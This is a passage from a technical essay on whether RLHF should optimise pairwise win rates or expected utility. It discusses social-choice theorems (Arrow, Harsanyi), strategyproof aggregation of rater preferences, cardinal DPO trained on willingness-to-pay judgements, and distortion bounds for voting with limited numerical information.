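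The test excluded wrong answers, so it left out the cases where backtracking would win by correcting a mistake. Whether backtracking loses overall depends on how often it corrects a wrong answer and how strongly raters dislike it when it doesn't. Suppose a direct strategy solves 70% of problems, and a backtracking strategy solves the same ones plus another 20%. Suppose also that raters always choose a correct answer over a wrong one and are indifferent between two wrong ones. If they prefer the direct answer 78% of the time when both are correct, backtracking wins only 40% of comparisons, even though it solves 90% of the problems. If they prefer the direct answer only 56% of the time, backtracking wins 56% of comparisons, and training to maximise win probability would favour it.

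## Which objective better reflects what people want

Someone who wants problems solved should prefer the backtracking strategy, even if raters dislike it. But developers mostly use comparisons where they cannot count solved problems, such as when deciding which of two explanations is clearer. In those cases, some researchers argue that the win rate itself is the right target, while others argue that developers should find out how much people care about the difference.

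### What comparison data can support

Zhang and Ranganath argue for win rate from the data. They call an evaluation of a model *grounded* in comparison data if it meets two conditions:

- Preference-consistency: with one prompt, one possible response and one opposing response, the evaluation is an increasing function h of the probability that people prefer the response. The same h applies to every prompt.
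- Prevalence-consistency: if a model mixes two ways of responding, its value is the average of their values, weighted by how often it uses each. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of opposing responses.

They prove that an evaluation is grounded exactly when it is the average of h(P(y, y′)) over the prompts, the model's responses y and the opponent's responses y′. This follows because any test is a mixture of single cases, so the second condition makes its value an average over those cases, and the first condition determines the value of each case.

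The theorem does not specify h. The plain win rate qualifies, and so does RLHF's average reward if the Bradley–Terry model holds, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them.

The conditions also assume much of what is in dispute. Suppose 90% of prompts ask for poems and 10% for medical advice, and a model wins 60% of comparisons on poems and 20% on medical advice. Its overall win rate is 56%. A developer who considers each medical prompt ten times as important would calculate a weighted average of 39%. Prevalence-consistency rules out this weighting because it counts medical prompts for more than their share of the test.

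Zhang and Ranganath defend the condition by saying that an evaluation should reflect the prompts the developer chose. The developer could get 39% by making medical prompts 53% of the test, but that would require the developer's own judgement of importance, which the comparisons don't contain. Changing the mix of prompts also can't make a dangerous error count for more than a clumsy sentence in answers to the same prompt. The theorem is therefore a good guide for someone who has only comparisons, but it gives no reason to rely on comparisons alone.

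### Limiting each rater's influence

A second argument for counting wins is that raters can exaggerate their scores. Suppose five raters score answers P and Q from 0 to 10. Four give P a 6 and Q a 5, and the fifth gives P a 4 and Q a 7. P wins by 28 points to 27. If the fifth rater instead reports 0 and 10, Q wins by 30 to 24. If the others exaggerate too, P wins by 40 to 10, which is equivalent to a vote of four to one. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) identifies this incentive as why voting with scores can lead to inefficient decisions. Counting wins also limits the damage from careless raters and from a few honest ones with extreme views.

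Collecting comparisons instead of scores doesn't provide this protection by itself. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons. A rater can steer the policy by misreporting their preferences so that their fitted function puts a large weight on a feature nobody cares about. In the worst case, one such rater can make a method that maximizes average reward perform almost arbitrarily badly.

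Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a method never lets any rater gain by lying, it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, where k is the number of raters. With 20 raters, that is 5%. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

Their compromise takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. If the weights are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 50, the mean is 11.2 and the median is 2. The fifth rater could report any number above 2 without changing the median. Under further assumptions about the data and the available policies, raters gain little from lying, and the resulting policy approaches the best one as the number of raters and the amount of data grow.

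However, the median discounts a true report of 50 as much as a false one. Using it would overlook the students who need the Pell Grant, just as a majority vote does. It is reasonable to limit the influence of any one report, but the limit doesn't have to be one win. A developer could cap each reported difference at ten times the typical one, which would limit the effect of lying while still letting a serious error outweigh several typos.

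### One vote each

The third argument for counting wins concerns groups. It has three premises, each of which has a reply.

1. *Nobody can observe whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.* Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed. Rough comparisons are common in practice, since almost anyone would say that losing a home is worse for one resident than a slightly longer drive is for another.
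2. *A group's decision should not depend on such comparisons.* Avoiding them has a cost. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarizes Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule can respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair without regard to other options, and avoid making one person a dictator. The Borda count fails because adding an option can reverse the order of two others, and majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Amartya Sen showed that this limitation changes once some comparisons between people are allowed.
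3. *Counting votes avoids the comparisons.* It avoids measuring them, but the result still depends on an exchange rate. A vote on the road gives a shorter drive and a lost home the same weight.

The best defence of equal votes is that they give everyone the same say and are easy to check. These are good reasons to use votes where people disagree about whose needs are greater. But they support voting as a fair procedure, which can still choose an option that does people less good.

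### Independence for a whole model

The case for expected utility begins with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply them to a developer's preferences between whole language models. They treat each prompt as a state of the world and each response as an outcome. The developer's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when some function r exists for which the developer always prefers the model with the higher

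sum over x and y of π(y | x) r(x, y)

The function r may differ from prompt to prompt. The only changes to r that preserve the preferences are multiplying all its values by the same positive number and adding a separate constant for each prompt. Differences in r are therefore comparable between prompts. If correcting a medical answer is worth five times as much as improving a poem on one valid scale, the same is true on every valid scale.

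The win rate against a fixed opponent is also an expected utility, so the axioms alone don't rule it out. But suppose a medical prompt and a poetry prompt are equally common, and a model goes from a sure loss to a sure win on each. The axioms allow the medical improvement to be worth a hundred times as much as the poetry one, while the win rate values them equally.

Lambert objects that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because people's preferences drift, depend on context and framing, and can be intransitive. This weakens the claim that a fitted reward measures a stable utility, but it isn't a reason to prefer win rates, which depend on the same unstable choices.

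Independence is also doubtful for whole models. Suppose two prompts ask the same political question in different languages. A developer may accept answer A to both or answer B to both, but not A to one and B to the other. No function r can represent this preference, because on the second prompt r would have to be higher for A than for B if the first prompt gets A, and lower if the first gets B. But prevalence-consistency adds up prompts in the same way, so this example counts against both objectives.

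### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi extended the argument to groups in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the theorem three premises:

- The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- Each person's own ranking satisfies them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the *ex ante Pareto* principle.

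The overall value of a lottery is then a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive this with two people, Ann and Bob, who receive fruit. Let each person's utility run from 0 for the worst fruit to 1 for the best, and let G(a, b) be the overall value when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, scaled so that G(0, 0) = 0 and G(1, 1) = 1.

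1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, while tails gives both 0. In the second, heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, while tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b. Each person faces the same chances in both, so the tosses are equally good overall, and G(a, b) = G(a, 0) + G(0, b).
2. Ann is indifferent between her fruit and a lottery that gives her the best fruit with probability a and the worst otherwise. If Bob gets 0 either way, the two are also equally good overall. So G(a, 0) = a · G(1, 0), and similarly G(0, b) = b · G(0, 1).
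3. Therefore G(a, b) = a · G(1, 0) + b · G(0, 1).

With equal weights of ½, utilities of 0.6 and 0.8 give an overall value of 0.7.

Counting wins can violate the third premise. Suppose every member of a group has the utilities in the opening example. They all prefer J to R, but R's outcome beats J's in 81% of draws, so a rule that counts wins over draws chooses R. If the members voted on the lotteries themselves, they would choose J unanimously. The conflict comes from comparing single outcomes, as raters do when they judge one response at a time.

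Critics have challenged each part of the argument. The economist Peter Diamond questioned the premise that the overall ranking should satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose Ann and Bob need the same indivisible medicine. With equal weights, giving it to Ann has the same value as tossing a coin for it, but many people think the coin is fairer. Harsanyi replied that acting for others requires, "if anything, higher standards of rationality". According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), Sen did not accept that the independence axiom was such a standard. According to the same paper, the premise also prevents society from being more cautious about risk than its members are.

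People who value equality can reject ex ante Pareto at step 1, because the first coin toss always leaves Ann and Bob in similar positions, while the second always benefits only one. Halpern and colleagues describe *Nash welfare*, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them. If one response gives everyone a utility of 2 and another gives half the people 3 and the rest 1, the averages are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for the first.

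Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, that the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which may not measure well-being. Suppose we could measure well-being separately, and everyone considered a sure 25 units as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. Utility could then be the square root of well-being. Giving two people 36 units each would produce a total utility of 12, while giving one 100 and the other 0 would produce 10. The first option would rank higher by total utility, although its total well-being would be 72 and the second's would be 100. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark examined attempts to answer this objection with measurement theory.

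Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise unit before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to use lotteries to define one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead add assumptions to the theorem to give its conclusion a utilitarian meaning. This dispute matters less than it seems for the choice between win rate and expected utility, because both sides are asking which cardinal quantity to add up and neither proposes counting wins.

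The theorem's most serious gap for practical use is that it doesn't determine the weights, because rescaling Ann's utilities changes her weight without changing her preferences. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem could not guarantee equal weights without giving cardinal meaning to each person's scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights from an additional indifference condition. Such derivations avoid comparing people directly, but someone must still accept the principle used instead.

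Harsanyi's theorem assumes the Pareto principle, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a group's ranking violates that principle only slightly, it is still close to a weighted sum of the members' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the theorem to justify averaging utilities across a language model's users, but notes that its utilities are defined over outcomes known for sure, while the theorem's are defined over lotteries. Ordinary preference data have the same limitation, because raters choose between two responses and never between lotteries.

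### The size of a failure

The simplest argument for expected utility is that people care how much harm a wrong answer does. Pairwise win probability counts a wrong answer that spoils a dinner and one that causes an overdose as one loss each.

Defenders of win rates can reply that developers should ban the worst failures separately and count wins among the remaining responses. This works well for failures that everyone recognizes. But developers usually cannot eliminate the risk of these failures. They must judge how bad a failure is to decide how much ordinary quality to give up in order to lower its risk from, say, one in 10,000 to one in 100,000.

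Expected utility can depend heavily on numbers nobody knows. If a disaster has a utility of −1 billion, lowering its estimated probability from one in a million to one in ten million raises expected utility by 900 but barely changes the win rate. For rare disasters, developers may have to choose between win rate, which ignores how bad the disaster is, and expected utility, which magnifies errors in its estimated probability. This uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about the exact numbers, but a rough estimate of −1 billion is still closer to what people care about than counting the disaster as no worse than a typo.

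### Why prompt-by-prompt comparisons are not enough

Even a developer who wants to maximize expected utility may lack the necessary data. Whitfill and Slocum prove this with two models that differ on only two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better medical answer and model 2 writes the better poem. A hospital values the better medical answer at 100 and the better poem at 1, while a poetry magazine values the medical answer at 1 and the poem at 2. The hospital should choose model 1, and the magazine should choose model 2.

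Both would nevertheless give the same answers when comparing responses to each prompt. A training method that uses only those answers receives identical data from both, so it must choose the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. As with Zhao and colleagues' theorem, the problem arises even for a single developer.

The proof shows that no method always finds the best model, but it doesn't show how much a method loses. It also assumes that raters never make mistakes, so we cannot use their errors to infer how much they care. The problem comes from what people are asked to compare. If we asked the hospital and the magazine which whole model they preferred, their different answers would settle the matter without either of them stating a number.

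Comparing whole models is rarely practical, because deciding between two chatbots might take a person weeks. But training does trade off performance on some examples against performance on others. In one DPO run, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

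Whitfill and Slocum address this by asking raters for their *willingness to pay*, the most they would spend to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Raters reported that giving an amount as well as a preference made each judgement take about 6–10% longer.

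Training then makes the difference in reward between two responses match the stated amount w. For direct training, this means replacing the fixed target 1/(2β) in the IPO loss with w/β. Whitfill and Slocum call the method cardinal DPO.

Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could also say which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials. Cardinal DPO was right in 44 of these and ordinary DPO in 16, including 12 trials that counted as right for both because the rater liked the two models equally. In the other 36, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and ordinary DPO four times.

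This is good evidence that the stated amounts contained information, but it probably overstates the benefit. The raters who gave the amounts also chose between the models, so they may have tried to be consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also say they tried several designs in pilots and expanded the one with promising results. The 83.3% figure is already high, which suggests that counting wins was usually enough for these raters.

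They then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the collected judgements. The first four rows show how often each method favoured the response that raters preferred in held-out data, and the last row shows wins against GPT-4 on difficult prompts.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
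| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal training did better where more was at stake and worse on style, as expected if the model has limited capacity and gives up small improvements for large ones. But the evidence is weak. Both methods were close to chance on held-out pairs, and Whitfill and Slocum report no standard errors. The style percentages equal 6/9 and 5/9, so they may come from few examples. The experiment also changed both the data and the loss function, so the squared error could explain some of the difference. Training an IPO model on the same pairs would have separated the two effects.

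A simulation shows how much it could help to know accurately how strongly people prefer one response to another. A reward model labelled pairs of responses, giving ordinary DPO only the winner and cardinal DPO the exact difference in reward, which human raters cannot supply. Cardinal DPO achieved 50% more average reward than ordinary DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000.

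### Problems with willingness to pay

The raters never paid anything, so their answers were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research from experimental economics that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. If everyone overstated every amount by the same proportion, training would be unaffected, because it depends only on relative amounts. But people could distort the results by exaggerating more about some topics, for instance by naming large sums for safety because this seems responsible. The raters also had to value medical advice that someone else would receive.

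Wealth is a harder problem, because a rich rater might pay $50 to avoid an error and a poor one $5 even if the error matters equally to both. Whitfill and Slocum remove this difference by dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. But if one rater offered less because the errors mattered less to them, the adjustment would still treat the two raters as equally concerned. Using money therefore doesn't avoid the problem of comparing utilities between people. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person, which is more plausible for small amounts than for what someone would pay to avoid an overdose.

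The final dataset came from five raters, too few to represent a chatbot's users. In a separate check, the raters agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

### Lotteries and graded comparisons

Choices between lotteries could measure how strongly people prefer one outcome to another without using money. A developer might choose between a model that is certain to improve a poem and one that corrects a medical answer with probability q but otherwise changes nothing. If the developer is indifferent when q is 2%, the medical correction is worth 50 times as much to them as the improved poem. This applies Ramsey's method to a model's behaviour, and it would measure the trade-off between the two improvements, which separate comparisons miss.

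Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying lottery choices in future work. The main difficulty is that people judge small probabilities poorly and often violate the independence axiom, as in Allais's example, so different questions could give different values for the same improvement. Lotteries also measure each person's preferences on a separate scale, so they would help a single developer more than a divided group.

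Many raters give graded answers, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces these to a winner and a loser before training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) presents a statistical method that uses the grades by learning thresholds for the difference in reward. A difference below the first threshold might mean "slightly better", and one above the second "much better". On held-out data, the method predicted the strength of preference to within one grade about 85% of the time. This is a lenient test, because on a five-point scale, always guessing the middle grade is within one grade of three of the five answers.

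Using grades takes little extra work because developers already collect them. But raters may call one poem "much better" than another and also call a correct dose "much better" than a fatal one. The method can learn that "much better" represents a large difference, but not that it means more on a medical prompt.

*ResponseRank* (2025) infers preference intensity from response times and agreement between raters, which require no extra questions. It assumes that within a group of similar comparisons, people choose faster or agree more when the difference between the options is larger. Agreement improved its reward models on real language data, but response times proved difficult to use. The method has not yet been tested in large-scale RLHF. Raters may also all agree when the difference is small, such as when the only difference is a typo.

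### How many numerical questions are enough

Developers may not need a number for every option. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, study voters who have ranked m options and can answer a few questions about their values. If each voter reports the values of their top λ options, choosing the option with the highest reported total guarantees a distortion of at most

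1 + (m − 1)/λ

For 100 options, this is 100 with one question per voter and 10.9 with ten.

A better method spreads the questions through the ranking. It first finds the lowest-ranked option that a voter considers at least half as good as their favourite. Because the ranking is already known, the method can start near the middle and keep halving the range, which takes about seven questions for 100 options. It then repeats the search for a quarter, an eighth and so on. This estimates the value of every option that matters to within a factor of two. The number of questions grows with the square of log m, where m is the number of options, and the distortion stays below a constant however large m is. Seven searches of seven questions are needed for 100 options, or 49 questions in total, and 20 searches of 20 questions for a million options, or 400 in total.

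Voters can also answer questions such as "Is this at least four times as good as that?", which are easier than naming a value. The guarantees still hold if each reported value is off by at most a constant factor, so voters do not need to give precise numbers. But for any fixed number of questions per voter, the worst-case distortion grows with the number of options.

In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) found that when voters' values are random, every voting rule that uses only rankings has high distortion even on average. The average case is more encouraging than the worst case if each voter considers every option either good or worthless, because asking each voter a single question then brings the average distortion close to the best possible.

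Knowing the relative strengths of voters' preferences can help too. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) describes a model in which voters and options are points in space, and an option is worse for a voter the farther away it is. A voting rule that uses how many times farther each voter is from one option than from another can keep the total distance between voters and the chosen option within √2 times the minimum for two options and twice the minimum for more.

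These results suggest that cardinal information is practical to collect, but applying them to language models requires further steps. A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to rank them all, so developers would have to question people about a small sample and train another model to predict the rest. The method also adds up different people's values, which requires a common scale, and it assumes that people answer honestly. Both problems are smaller when one developer applies a single standard to many prompts. The developer has no reason to exaggerate, since there are no other voters to outweigh, and can set the scale directly by deciding, for example, how many bad poems count as much as one wrong medical dose.
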